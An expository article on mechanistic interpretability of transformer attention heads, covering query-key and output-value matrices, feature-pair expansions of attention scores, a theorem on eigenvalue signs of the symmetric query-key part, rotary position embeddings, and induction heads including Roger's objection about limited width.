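# Exact descriptions of transformer attention heads and their limits

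## What an attention head computes, and what an exact description would be

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of items, most often pieces of text. Nearly all large language models are transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. The transformer's distinctive part is the attention head, which moves information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. In "Montreal is where she grew up, and she speaks", a head at "speaks" can bring over information from "Montreal" that later layers can use to predict "French". GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model often used as a test case, has 144 heads.

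Anyone who has a model's files can read every number in an attention head and repeat every multiplication. But people lack an account of this arithmetic that a person could state, check, and use to predict the head's behaviour on new text. The search for such accounts belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of that field, traces the difficulty to training, because people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. The survey also recounts an early dispute about attention weights, which are easy to plot. Researchers disagreed about whether such plots explain a model. A plot shows where a head attended in one text, but not why it attended there or where it would attend in a different text.

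### From tokens to attention weights

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words, word fragments or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) studies small models with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. In those models, "Ralph" with a space before it is a single token, but without the space it splits into "R" and "alph".

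The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and keeps one vector per position. Every layer reads from these vectors and adds its results back to them. The running sum is called the residual stream, and its number of dimensions is the model's width, d_model. The width was 512 in the original transformer and can reach tens of thousands in large models. Attention heads are the only components that carry information from one position to another. The layers also contain multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately.

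Each head has four weight matrices: W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. Write x_t for the residual vector at the current position t, and x_i for the vector at some position i, which is either t itself or earlier. The head first computes a query for the current position, and a key and a value for each position it can draw on:

q_t = W_Q x_t,  k_i = W_K x_i,  v_i = W_V x_i

These vectors are short. The original transformer had eight heads per layer, and each query or key had 64 numbers; this is the head dimension, d_head. The head then compares the query with each key by a dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results:

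score(t, i) = q_t · k_i / √d_head

The division keeps the scores in a moderate range. If the entries of a query and a key were independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance d_head, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large dot products would stall training. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to one:

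weight(t, i) = exp(score(t, i)) / Σ_j exp(score(t, j))

In a language model the sum over j stops at the current position. The model enforces this by setting the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, so that their weights are zero. Finally the head averages the values by weight and converts the average back to full width:

output(t) = W_O Σ_i weight(t, i) v_i

The model adds this output to the residual stream at position t.

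### Where to look and what to copy

Queries and keys are intermediate results, and a little substitution removes them. Since q_t is W_Q x_t and k_i is W_K x_i, their dot product equals x_t^T W_Q^T W_K x_i. Elhage and colleagues merged the two middle matrices into one, the query-key form W_QK = W_Q^T W_K. They did the same on the output side with the output-value map W_OV = W_O W_V. The whole head then reads:

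output(t) = Σ_i weight(t, i) W_OV x_i, where the weights are the softmax of x_t^T W_QK x_i / √d_head

W_QK settles where the head looks, and W_OV settles what it copies from there.

Running a model with W_QK would be inefficient, because it is larger than the two matrices it replaces. With a width of 512 and a head dimension of 64, W_Q and W_K together hold 65,536 numbers, while W_QK holds 262,144. The larger matrix carries no extra information, because its rank cannot exceed the head dimension. Its advantage is that it does not depend on the choice of coordinates for queries and keys. Rotating all queries and keys by the same rotation leaves every dot product unchanged, so the individual entries of a query are arbitrary and only the product of the two matrices has a fixed meaning.

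The split also shows that, apart from a normalization step described below, a head is non-linear only because its attention weights depend on its input. Elhage and colleagues suggest running a model once, recording all the attention weights, and then running it again with those weights held fixed. In the second run, each head is a linear function of its input.

Because of this form, a head's influence on the next token in a one-layer model without MLPs has two factors. One depends on the earlier and current tokens, and the other depends on the earlier and predicted tokens. Neither depends on all three, so if one head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found mistakes of this kind when they read the weights of small trained models.

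Position information and layer normalization make the formula above longer in real models. In the original design, the model adds a position vector to each token's vector. *On attention heads and bilinear forms* (O'Desky, 2026) expands the resulting score into four terms, which pair content with content, content with position, position with content, and position with position. Many newer models instead use rotary position embeddings, which rotate the query by an amount that depends on its distance from the key. A head in such a model effectively has a different query-key matrix for each distance, instead of a single W_QK. Layer normalization rescales the residual vector before it enters the head. Most of this step can be folded into the neighbouring weights, but the rescaling factor cannot, because it differs from vector to vector.

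### Scores as sums over pairs of features

The score x_t^T W_QK x_i is a bilinear form, which means it is linear in each vector when the other is fixed. Doubling the query-side vector doubles the score, and if that vector is a sum of two parts, the score is the sum of the scores each part would give alone. The same holds on the key side, so the score multiplies out like (a + b)(c + d) = ac + ad + bc + bd.

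This becomes useful when the parts mean something. A feature is a direction in the residual stream that stands for something recognisable, such as "the current word is a name". Suppose each residual vector is a sum of feature directions d_j, each multiplied by a strength f_j that says how strongly the feature is present. Then, leaving out the constant √d_head, the score is a sum over all pairs of a query feature j and a key feature k:

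score(t, i) = Σ_j Σ_k f_j(x_t) f_k(x_i) (d_j^T W_QK d_k)

*Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) uses this expansion. The last bracket is the interaction between two features. It depends only on the model's weights and the chosen directions, so one can compute it just once, even though the strengths change with the text.

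For example, suppose the query contains feature a at strength 2 and feature b at strength 1. Key 1 contains feature c and key 2 contains feature d, each at strength 1. The interaction between a and c is 1, the interaction between b and d is 3, and all others are 0. Key 1 then scores 2 × 1 × 1 = 2, and key 2 scores 1 × 1 × 3 = 3. Softmax turns these scores into attention weights of e² / (e² + e³) ≈ 0.27 and e³ / (e² + e³) ≈ 0.73. A third key containing both c and d at strength 1 would score 2 + 3 = 5.

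| Key | Features | Score | Weight with two keys | Weight with three keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | 2 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| 2 | d | 3 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| 3 | c and d | 5 | – | 0.84 |

Key 2 still has the same features and a score of 3, and the b–d interaction still accounts for all of that score, but its share of attention has fallen from 0.73 to 0.11. A complete explanation of one score is therefore only part of an explanation of one attention weight. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which applies the expansion to a production model, lists this competition between positions as a limitation of its method, because explaining why a head attended to one position may require knowing why it didn't attend to the others.

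O'Desky writes out the derivatives of softmax, which quantify the competition between positions. A small rise in one position's score raises that position's weight w at the rate w(1 − w) and lowers every other weight at a rate equal to the product of the two weights. With two keys, adding 0.1 to key 2's score raises its weight by about 0.02. With the third key present, the same change raises it by only about 0.01. The effect of a pair of features on attention therefore depends on the rest of the text.

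Adding the same amount to every score also leaves the softmax weights unchanged. If every key contains the same constant component, the term that pairs a query feature with that component adds such an amount, so (normalization aside) it has no effect on the weights. Kamath and colleagues list the terms of a score by magnitude, and a term like this could be near the top of the list without affecting attention.

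### Where the features come from

The example took its features as given. In a trained model, the residual vector has no labels, and its individual coordinates need not mean anything, because rotating the whole residual stream, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Language models also seem to represent many more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Since a 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, features in superposition must overlap, and this overlap can produce a small interaction between two unrelated features.

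The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the vectors of the first. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, describe its two halves. An encoder computes a strength for each entry in a large dictionary of features, and most strengths come out as zero on any given input. A decoder then adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant vector called the bias. The result only approximates the original vector, so an equation needs one more term:

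x = Σ_j f_j(x) d_j + bias + error

Substituting this into both sides of the query-key form turns the score into a sum of feature–feature terms and terms that involve a bias or an error. Kamath and colleagues keep all of these terms, so they add up to the attention score. Friedman and colleagues leave out the error, so their expansion matches the model's score only to the extent that the autoencoder's reconstruction is accurate.

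Keeping the error makes the sum exact by definition, because the error is whatever the features miss. A dictionary of random directions would also give an exact sum, with a larger error, so exactness is no evidence that the features are the right ones. The score can also be split into parts other than features. *Copy Suppression*, a 2023 study of one head in GPT-2 small, splits the same kind of score by origin, with one term for what each earlier MLP or head wrote into the residual stream. This split and the feature expansion are both correct.

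Even a well-trained dictionary contains many features that are hard to put into words. Liu and Deng tested whether a feature pushes the model's output towards a coherent group of tokens, such as variants of one word. About a quarter of the features passed, averaged over layers, in two of Google's Gemma-2 models. The figure depends on thresholds they chose, and a feature that fails may still be understandable in some other way. But they point out that a feature can shift a head's queries or keys without matching any recognisable token, and an expansion of the score will include such features.

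### Four senses of "exact"

Researchers have offered several kinds of precise description for attention heads, and "exact" means something different for each.

The weakest standard for an exact description is an algebraic rewriting that loses nothing. The query-key form meets it, and so does the feature expansion with its error terms. Such rewritings are easy to get, because most of a head is linear algebra and its products can be regrouped or multiplied out, but they can be too large to grasp. For a one-layer model, Elhage and colleagues multiplied the output-value map by the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions. The resulting table lists how each token, when a head attends to it, changes the prediction for every token in the vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens, the table for a single head has about 2.5 billion entries. They compare their understanding of the model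 to that of someone who can query a large database, and who fully understands the algorithm but can't hold all the contents in mind. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about neural networks in general. In an obvious sense, people already know every low-level causal fact about a model, since its weights and activation functions account for everything it does, but its behaviour is still opaque to them.

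A short symbolic rule is a much more demanding kind of description. Friedman and colleagues give the example "[Canadian city] … speaks → English": when a Canadian city appears earlier and the current word is "speaks", promote "English". One such rule replaces many entries of the table, and a reader can apply it to untested sentences. The rewriting does not supply such rules. The table's 2.5 billion entries do have structure, since they all pass through the narrow head dimension. With 64 dimensions, about 6.4 million numbers generate the whole table, which is a large saving but still far from a rule. The feature expansion has a similar problem, because the number of feature pairs grows with the square of the dictionary size. A dictionary of 20,000 features has 400 million interactions for one head.

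Keeping only the large terms in a score is risky because softmax exponentiates the scores. A hundred omitted terms of 0.03 each would add 3 to a position's score, which multiplies its weight relative to every other position by e³, or about 20. Whether a head has a short rule depends on what it learned, and algebra alone cannot guarantee one. It is also unclear what would count as a rule. The glossary of *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points to formal definitions for a circuit, an intervention and several other terms, but it lists "N/A" as the formal definition of "mechanistic explanation", which it describes as a symbolic algorithm that people can understand and that explains the model's computation.

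A proved bound on a model's behaviour is certain but need not be readable. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove statements of the form "on inputs from this distribution, the model's average accuracy is at least b". An empty proof establishes only a worthless bound, while a brute-force proof finds the exact accuracy by running the model on every possible input, which quickly becomes infeasible. Understanding the mechanism allows proofs between these extremes, because the prover can check a few kinds of case instead of every input. The proof must assume the worst possible values for whatever remains unexplained, so a vague or mistaken account gives a weak bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) proposes grading explanations this way, measuring accuracy by the tightness of the bound and simplicity by the length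 of the proof. The idea has a limit, however, because a brute-force proof gives a perfect bound but no insight.

The remaining sense concerns what happens when someone changes the model's internals. In the example above, the description "the head prefers key 2 because b matches d" implies that if b is removed from the query, key 2's score should fall to 0, which with two keys leaves it a weight of about 0.12. The description holds under this intervention if the real head does the same. The theory of causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues develop as a foundation for interpretability, turns this into a general test. The experimenter runs the model on one text, records some internal quantity, and inserts it into a run on another text, then makes the matching swap in the proposed algorithm and compares the two results. The share of swaps on which the results agree is the interchange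 intervention accuracy, which *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes as a graded measure of faithfulness. When the accuracy is 100 per cent, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) says that the algorithm "exactly abstracts" the network.

An algorithm can pass this test and still leave out most of the network's detail, because the test checks only the quantities the algorithm includes. This sense of "exact" is therefore the best suited to short descriptions. Neural networks also suit the test unusually well because, as Geiger and colleagues note, experimenters can measure and set every variable in a network with perfect precision, which nobody can do with the weather or an economy.

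The weak point is the choice of interventions. To test a circuit, a small part of the model thought to perform a task, researchers often replace all signals from outside it with averages, zeros or values from other texts. The circuit then runs under conditions that never occur in the intact model. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports pairs of equally sized circuits in which the one with the better faithfulness score was worse at reproducing the intact model's behaviour on new examples. This happened with three ways of computing the score, and it also misdirected the automatic search for circuits.

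## What the query-key weights show by themselves

O'Desky studied the query-key forms of all 9,512 heads in fourteen language models, without running the models on any text. The smallest was a Pythia model with 48 heads, and the largest was Mistral-Small-24B, with 1,280. One pattern held in every head, and it follows from the architecture. Several looser patterns come from training, and most have no explanation yet.

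### Symmetric and antisymmetric parts

Write B(x, y) = x^T W_QK y for the score of a residual vector x on the query side and a residual vector y on the key side, leaving out the constant √d_head. Swapping x and y usually changes the score. Every such form splits in exactly one way into a symmetric part S, which ignores the swap, and an antisymmetric part T, which changes sign:

S(x, y) = ½ (B(x, y) + B(y, x)),  T(x, y) = ½ (B(x, y) − B(y, x))

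Suppose a head gives a score of 5 with "dog" as the query and "cat" as the key, and a score of 1 the other way round. Then S is 3 in both cases, while T is +2 in the first and −2 in the second. *The Routing and Filtering Structure of Attention* (Jamil and Kapadia, 2026) interprets S as how relevant two tokens are to each other regardless of direction, and T as the part that directs attention from one to the other. T(x, x) is always zero, so a vector's score with itself comes entirely from S.

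Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, removed S and T separately from each head of GPT-2 small and measured how much worse the model predicted ordinary text. Summed over the heads, removing S did 6.7 times as much damage as removing T. But T was vital to a few heads. On a test with repeated sequences, removing it from a single head raised the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, from 0.21 to 1.77. Li found no measure based on the eigenvalues or the size of T that predicted which heads would depend on it.

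### Why half the eigenvalues are negative

A symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular directions p_i, called eigenvectors, each with a number λ_i, its eigenvalue. Together they give the score of any vector with itself:

S(x, x) = Σ_i λ_i (p_i · x)²

Components of x along eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues raise this score, and components along those with negative eigenvalues lower it. O'Desky found that in every head, S has as many positive eigenvalues as the head dimension, and the same number of negative ones. In GPT-2 small, which has width 768 and head dimension 64, each head's S has 64 positive eigenvalues, 64 negative ones and 640 zeros.

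The proof takes a few lines. Write Q and K for W_Q and W_K, N for the width and n for the head dimension. Since T(x, x) is zero, S(x, x) is the dot product of Qx and Kx, and for any two vectors

Qx · Kx = ¼ |Qx + Kx|² − ¼ |Qx − Kx|²

S has at most n positive eigenvalues. If it had more, their eigenvectors would span a space of more than n dimensions. The condition Qx + Kx = 0 consists of only n linear equations, so some nonzero x in that space would satisfy it. S(x, x) would then be zero or negative by the identity but positive by the eigenvalue formula, which is impossible. The same argument with Qx − Kx shows that S has at most n negative eigenvalues.

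S also cannot have fewer if the 2n rows of Q and K are linearly independent, which requires the head dimension to be at most half the width. As a matrix, 2S equals K^T Q + Q^T K, so 2Sx is a combination of the rows of K, with the entries of Qx as coefficients, plus a combination of the rows of Q, with the entries of Kx as coefficients. Because the rows are independent, 2Sx is zero only if Qx and Kx are both zero. These are 2n independent equations, so S vanishes on a subspace of dimension N − 2n. The other 2n eigenvalues are nonzero, and n must be positive and n negative.

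Almost every choice of Q and K meets the condition, including the random weights a model has before training. The exceptions are special cases such as Q = K, where no eigenvalue is negative. So in an ordinary head, training can change the sizes of the eigenvalues and the directions of their eigenvectors, but not how many eigenvalues have each sign.

### A head that avoids its own token

This affects a published explanation of one head. In *The Self-Hating Attention Head*, Migliarini (2025) studied a head in the second layer of GPT-2 small that attends to words of the same category as the current one, but not to the word itself. From "cat" it attends to "dog" and "horse" but not to another "cat". The symmetric part alone reproduces this pattern. Migliarini reported that 33 of its 64 eigenvalues were negative and took this as a sign that the self-suppression has a structural basis.

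O'Desky points out that the matrix has 128 nonzero eigenvalues, and that the 33 negative ones were counted among only the 64 largest in magnitude. Of all 128, 64 are negative and 64 are positive. GPT-2's duplicate-token heads, which attend to earlier copies of the current word, have the same even split, so the number of negative eigenvalues cannot explain why this head avoids earlier copies.

The sizes of the eigenvalues could still make words score low with themselves, if the vectors for ordinary words lie mainly along directions where S is strongly negative. Migliarini tested something close to this by multiplying all the negative eigenvalues by a chosen factor and recomputing the scores. With a factor of 0 or −0.5, words scored higher with themselves, and the semantic categories stayed intact. The higher scores would occur in any head, because shrinking the negative terms of a sum or making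 them positive always raises it. The survival of the categories is more informative, since the algebra doesn't guarantee it.

Other analyses also use the sizes of the eigenvalues. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) divides the sum of the eigenvalues of the whole query-key form by the sum of their magnitudes, and describes a head with a ratio of −0.65 as inhibitory. O'Desky's theorem doesn't determine this ratio. The difference between counting eigenvalues and measuring their sizes also matters for the heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku that check correctness, where Kamath and colleagues look at eigenvalue signs.

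### What training does shape

Trained heads tend to have more symmetric query-key forms than random ones. In a random form, the symmetric part S accounts for about half of the sum of the squared entries. In O'Desky's survey, between 76 and 99 per cent of each model's heads were above that baseline. This tendency remains unexplained in the survey's fourteen models, which all learned to predict the next token. *The underlying structures of self-attention* (Saponati, Sager and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason for symmetry in models that learn to fill in missing words from the text on both sides. In that kind of training, each pair of tokens changes the query-key form in a nearly symmetric way. For next-token training, the paper derives a different effect, a few columns with unusually large entries.

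The eigenvalues of S usually form two humps, one on each side of zero. The theorem guarantees equal numbers on the two sides but does not determine the position or shape of the humps. When each side is sorted by size, the positive and negative eigenvalues are roughly proportional to each other, with a median error of 13 per cent. The positive side is clearly larger in 57 per cent of heads and the negative side in 14 per cent, though the second figure ranges from 0.3 to 39 per cent across models. If a head should be called suppressing based on its weights alone, this imbalance is a better criterion than the number of negative eigenvalues, because it results from training.

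O'Desky's least expected finding concerns what the paper calls a profile, four shares that add up to one. The share a belongs to the antisymmetric part. The other three come from lining up the sorted positive and negative eigenvalues: b measures how far the two lists match, c the excess on the positive side, and d the excess on the negative side. The simplest possible form has rank one, which means it compares a single query direction u with a single key direction v. If u and v have length 1 and t is their dot product, its profile is

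a = b = (1 − t²)/2, with c = t² and d = 0 if t is positive, or c = 0 and d = t² if t is negative

In thirteen of the fourteen models, the profiles of trained heads cluster near this family. Yet the heads are nowhere near rank one. The participation ratio, an estimate of how many directions a matrix really uses, is 1 for a rank-one form and n for a form that uses n directions equally. Its median over the survey was 48.5, and fewer than 1 per cent of heads were below 2. (The small trained model in the section on finding the largest number does have a nearly rank-one form.)

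Part of the clustering is unsurprising. Random forms have a profile close to (½, ½, 0, 0), which already belongs to the family. If the positive and negative eigenvalues are proportional, the larger list exceeds the smaller at every entry, so either c or d must be zero. The equality of a and b and the proportionality itself remain unexplained. O'Desky doesn't know whether these regularities come from how a head builds its form from Q and K, from the training procedure, or from the data, and adds that they do not determine what a head computes.

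### Rewriting queries and keys

All of these results concern W_QK, because the individual entries of queries and keys are arbitrary. Rotating all queries and keys together leaves every score unchanged, and so does doubling the first entry of every query while halving the first entry of every key, so even the size of an entry has no fixed meaning. More generally, if M is any invertible d_head × d_head matrix, replacing W_K by M W_K and W_Q by (M^T)⁻¹ W_Q leaves every score unchanged. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, recall a theorem that, apart from exceptional weights, two attention layers without rotary embeddings compute the same function only if one can be turned into the other by such changes, the corresponding changes to W_V and W_O, and reordering the heads.

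In GPT-2 small, a head's W_Q and W_K hold 2 × 64 × 768 = 98,304 numbers, not counting biases. Subtracting the 64² = 4,096 degrees of freedom in the choice of M leaves 94,208 independent values that determine the head's query-key form.

| Description of one head's scores in GPT-2 small | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Free numbers in the query-key form | 94,208 |
| Entries of W_Q and W_K | 98,304 |
| Entries of W_QK written out in full | 589,824 |
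| Score for every pair of tokens | about 2.5 billion |

The token table is about 27,000 times larger than the form that generates it. Given the token vectors, which all the heads share, the table adds no information to the form. But it is easier to read than the form's 94,208 numbers because its rows and columns are labeled with tokens.

### A different form at every distance

With rotary position embeddings (RoPE), a head's query-key form changes with the distance between query and key. RoPE groups the dimensions of a query or key into pairs and treats each pair as a point in a plane, which it rotates by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the model compares a query with a key, only the difference between their positions matters. For a key Δ positions back, the form is

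W_QK(Δ) = W_Q^T R(Δ) W_K

where R(Δ) rotates every plane by its own multiple of Δ. *AdaRoPE* (2026) gives the usual choice of speeds. With a head dimension of 64 there are 32 planes. The fastest turns by one radian per token, so it completes a circle about every six tokens, while the slowest needs about 47,000. Fast planes can separate neighbouring positions, and slow ones hardly change over a paragraph.

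If a query has entries (q₁, q₂) in a plane that turns by θ per token, and a key has entries (k₁, k₂), that plane adds

cos(Δθ) (q₁k₁ + q₂k₂) + sin(Δθ) (q₁k₂ − q₂k₁)

to the score. Take a query (1, 0) and a key (0, 1) in the fastest plane. Their contribution is 0 at distance zero, 0.84 at distance one, 0.91 at distance two and −0.76 at distance four.

O'Desky's theorem holds at each distance separately, because rotating the queries keeps the rows of Q and K independent. In the survey, however, O'Desky measured the form for the two RoPE models only at distance zero, where every sine term vanishes. Those terms can be essential. When Li removed them from a single head of Pythia-410m that attends to the previous token, the model's loss on repeated sequences rose from 0.52 to 2.24. Li also trained small RoPE models under a penalty that made the distance-zero form almost perfectly symmetric. The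 models still learned heads that attend to the previous token, using the sine terms to tell the two directions apart. So a symmetric form at distance zero is not evidence that a RoPE head ignores direction.

RoPE also removes most of the freedom to rewrite queries and keys. A general matrix M would mix planes that turn at different speeds, so the changes to queries and keys would no longer cancel at every distance. Tran and colleagues prove that the only remaining freedom is to rotate and rescale within each plane. For a head dimension of 64, that leaves 64 free numbers instead of 4,096. Individual coordinates are still arbitrary, but the planes can no longer be mixed, so each plane's contribution to a score is well defined.

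### Which inputs occur

*A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) uses the RoPE formula to measure how much a head's form changes with distance, relative to its size at distance zero. If the measure is zero, the head's scores cannot depend on any of the distances tested, whatever the text. A high value means that the head can respond to distance, but it may not do so on the inputs it receives, so Bento describes the measure as one of capacity rather than use.

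The same limitation applies to all of O'Desky's survey. An attention score depends on two residual vectors as well as the matrix between them, so a large eigenvalue has no effect if the model never produces vectors with a component along the corresponding eigenvector.

Migliarini's head is unusually easy to analyze. Replacing the outputs of earlier components with their averages showed that its attention pattern depends almost entirely on the token embeddings and the first MLP. Each token can therefore be represented by a single vector, which let Migliarini compute the scores for the whole vocabulary. Scores peaked for pairs of vectors with a cosine similarity of about 0.95, which is consistent with a head that attends more to closely related words than to the same word. Finding that peak required the token vectors as well as W_QK.

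Most heads beyond the first layer have no such list. Elhage and colleagues show that in a two-layer model, a second-layer head reads vectors to which first-layer heads have already added information from other positions. The vector for "cat" then varies with the text before it, so a complete list would need an entry for every possible preceding text.

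## Induction heads and the limits of a narrow model

Earlier heads add information to the residual stream, which makes a later head's inputs hard to list but also lets that head do things no first-layer head can. The best-known example is the induction head, which continues a repeated pattern by predicting B after "A B … A". Elhage and colleagues discovered these heads in small models without MLPs and worked out which matrices could produce them. The interpretability researcher Fabien Roger later objected that the matrices in real models seem too narrow to produce induction heads.

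### One layer: tables of skip-trigrams

Elhage and colleagues start with a model that has no attention heads. An embedding matrix, W_E, turns the current token into a vector, and an unembedding matrix, W_U, turns that vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. The product W_U W_E is a table with one logit for each pair of current and next tokens, so it can only capture which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

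With one layer of heads, each head adds a term of its own. Write a_i for the vector that is 1 at the entry for the token at position i and 0 everywhere else. Leaving out normalization and biases,

logits(t) = W_U W_E a_t + Σ_heads Σ_i weight(t, i) W_U W_OV W_E a_i

Another table, W_E^T W_QK W_E, gives the attention score for each pair of tokens, ignoring position. A head's effect therefore involves three tokens: an earlier token it attends to, the current token, and a next token it makes more or less likely. Elhage and colleagues call this a skip-trigram. One of their examples is "Israel … K → nes", where "K" and "nes" begin "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament.

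Most heads in these models use much of their capacity for copying. Some specialize in completing split words. At the fragment "R", for example, such a head attends to an earlier, unsplit "Ralph" and predicts "alph". To count the copying heads, Elhage and colleagues computed the eigenvalues of W_U W_OV W_E for each head. A positive eigenvalue means, roughly, that a group of tokens raises the logits of its own members. By this measure, 10 of 12 heads were copying. Elhage and colleagues warn that the measure doesn't prove a head copies, since a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still make some tokens less likely to repeat. O'Desky's theorem about equal numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues concerns the symmetric part of W_QK, so it doesn't apply to these eigenvalues.

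The tables specify a one-layer model completely, but its skip-trigrams are not independent, because positions compete for attention. If an earlier token gets a very high attention score but has no effect on the logits, it stops the head's other skip-trigrams from working.

### Two layers: matching and copying

A head in a one-layer model cannot perform induction this way. It would have to attend to B because A came before it, but at that stage the vector for B contains no information about A. In a two-layer model, a first-layer head can add that information to the vector for B.

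Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways an earlier head can affect a later one. The earlier head's output can feed into the later head's queries (Q-composition), keys (K-composition) or values (V-composition). Q-composition and K-composition change where the later head attends, and induction uses K-composition. V-composition changes what the later head moves, and the two heads then act like one additional head, whose attention pattern and output-value map are the products of theirs.

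Take a passage about the Dursleys, the family in *Harry Potter*, in a model that splits their name into "D", "urs" and "ley". When "urs" appears for the second time, the model should predict "ley". Write a for the token vector of "urs" and b for that of "ley". A previous-token head in the first layer attends from each position to the one before it, so at the first "ley" it adds a transformed copy of a. The vector at that position becomes

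b + W_OV^prev a

At the second "urs", the induction head forms its query from a. Its score for the position of "ley", leaving out the constant √d_head, is

a^T W_QK b + a^T W_QK W_OV^prev a

The first term compares "urs" with "ley", as a one-layer head would. The second compares "urs" with the token before "ley", which is also "urs", so this term should be large. The head then attends to "ley" and brings W_OV (b + W_OV^prev a) to the current position. For the model to predict "ley", the W_OV b part must raise the logit of "ley" above the other logits.

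The rule thus needs two tables with large entries on the diagonal, where each token meets itself:

matching: W_E^T W_QK W_OV^prev W_E,  copying: W_U W_OV W_E

In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied, both tables had strongly positive eigenvalues for every induction head. The heads also worked on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. If the current token had not appeared before, they attended to the first token of the text and did almost nothing.

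The original paper traced these heads to a single previous-token head. A later correction fixed a bug in the code that measured composition, and the corrected figures show that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. This is consistent with the equations, which the paper had described as the minimal way to build an induction head.

Training can also produce the minimal version. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer model with one head per layer on lists of items and labels. Each list was followed by one of its items, and the model had to supply that item's label. When they rewrote the weights in terms of token and position vectors, a single diagonal or near-diagonal line dominated each matrix. The lines corresponded to attending to the previous position,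 matching the token fetched from there, and outputting the token the second head had found.

Muşat and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model, weights that start at zero stay in a 19-dimensional subspace throughout training, however large the model is. The proof assumes that the training data have no preferred directions. In their experiments, only three of the 19 dimensions grew large, one for each of the steps above.

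But the model whose weights they visualized had a vocabulary of only 32 tokens. The simplified model also stores each head's output in a separate slot instead of adding it to the residual stream. They point out that this is equivalent to having a residual stream so wide that its contents hardly overlap.

### Roger's objection

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, write that the induction rule "applies regardless of what A and B are". A note adds that some heads may specialize in certain tokens. They also define induction heads by behaviour: when a random sequence repeats, the head attends to the token that followed the current one last time and raises its predicted probability. *Some common confusion about induction heads* points out that this differs from the earlier definition, which describes a mechanism in two-layer models. A head in a large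 model can pass the behavioural test without using the matrices above.

Roger's objection is that the mechanism has to carry a lot of information in few dimensions. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens is far larger than the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's residual stream, or the 64 dimensions of each of its heads. Roger tested a smaller model with two attention layers, and gives its width as 256 and its head dimension as 32. (The name of one such model, Nanda's *Attn_Only_2L512W_C4_Code*, suggests a width of 512, so Roger's figures may be too low.) The position of B has to hold both B and a copy of A, plus anything that other parts of the model need there. The information that moves from there to the last position must still identify B after passing through a few dozen numbers.

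Roger considers two ways a model might do this. In the first, B occupies only part of the residual stream, and the previous-token head writes a compressed copy of A into the rest. A rough copy of A may still match, but the compressed B must keep enough detail for the model to predict the exact token.

In the second version, the previous-token head subtracts A at the position of B, which then holds B − A. The induction head uses this vector to find the match and then copies it to the last position. The residual stream there already contains A, so adding B − A leaves B. This version doesn't need separate subspaces, but A cancels only if it is still accurate enough after being copied twice.

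To test these ideas, Roger built sequences in which A and B follow ten random tokens, and ten more random tokens come before the second A. As a control, he shuffled everything except the final A, so that B was still present but almost never came right after A. Induction strength is the difference in the log-odds of B between the two cases:

strength = log [P(B) / (1 − P(B))] in the original − log [P(B) / (1 − P(B))] in the shuffled text

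A strength of 3 means that the order of the tokens multiplies the odds of B by about 20. For each of the first 10,000 tokens in the vocabulary, Roger averaged the strength over 256 sequences with that token as A, and over another 256 with it as B.

Induction was fairly strong for almost every token, which makes it unlikely that the model saves space by handling only a small subset. But the strength varied greatly from token to token, about as much with the choice of A as with the choice of B. This counts against the first hypothesis, which predicts more variation with B, the token that must be copied accurately. The second hypothesis places heavy demands on both tokens, so it does not obviously conflict with this result.

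Roger then measured how much the same sequences raised the probability of tokens similar to B. The similar tokens' gain in log-odds was roughly halfway between those of B and random tokens. The gain fell sharply from B to its nearest neighbour, but only a little from the first neighbour to the fifteenth. Neither hypothesis predicts this pattern. Roger suggests that the presence of B in the text might matter in some further way. A simple tendency to repeat any token already in the text would not explain this pattern, because it would also raise B's logit in the shuffled control, and subtracting the control would largely remove the effect.

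Some tokens are much more likely than others to be followed by the same token twice in a text. Even a very wide model could therefore predict better by using induction more for some tokens than for others, so the uneven strengths may not be due to limited width.

### Telling tokens apart and copying them

Roger's argument combines two requirements. The model has to tell 50,000 tokens apart, and it has to copy one of them without interference from the others. The first requirement is much easier to meet than you would expect from the numbers.

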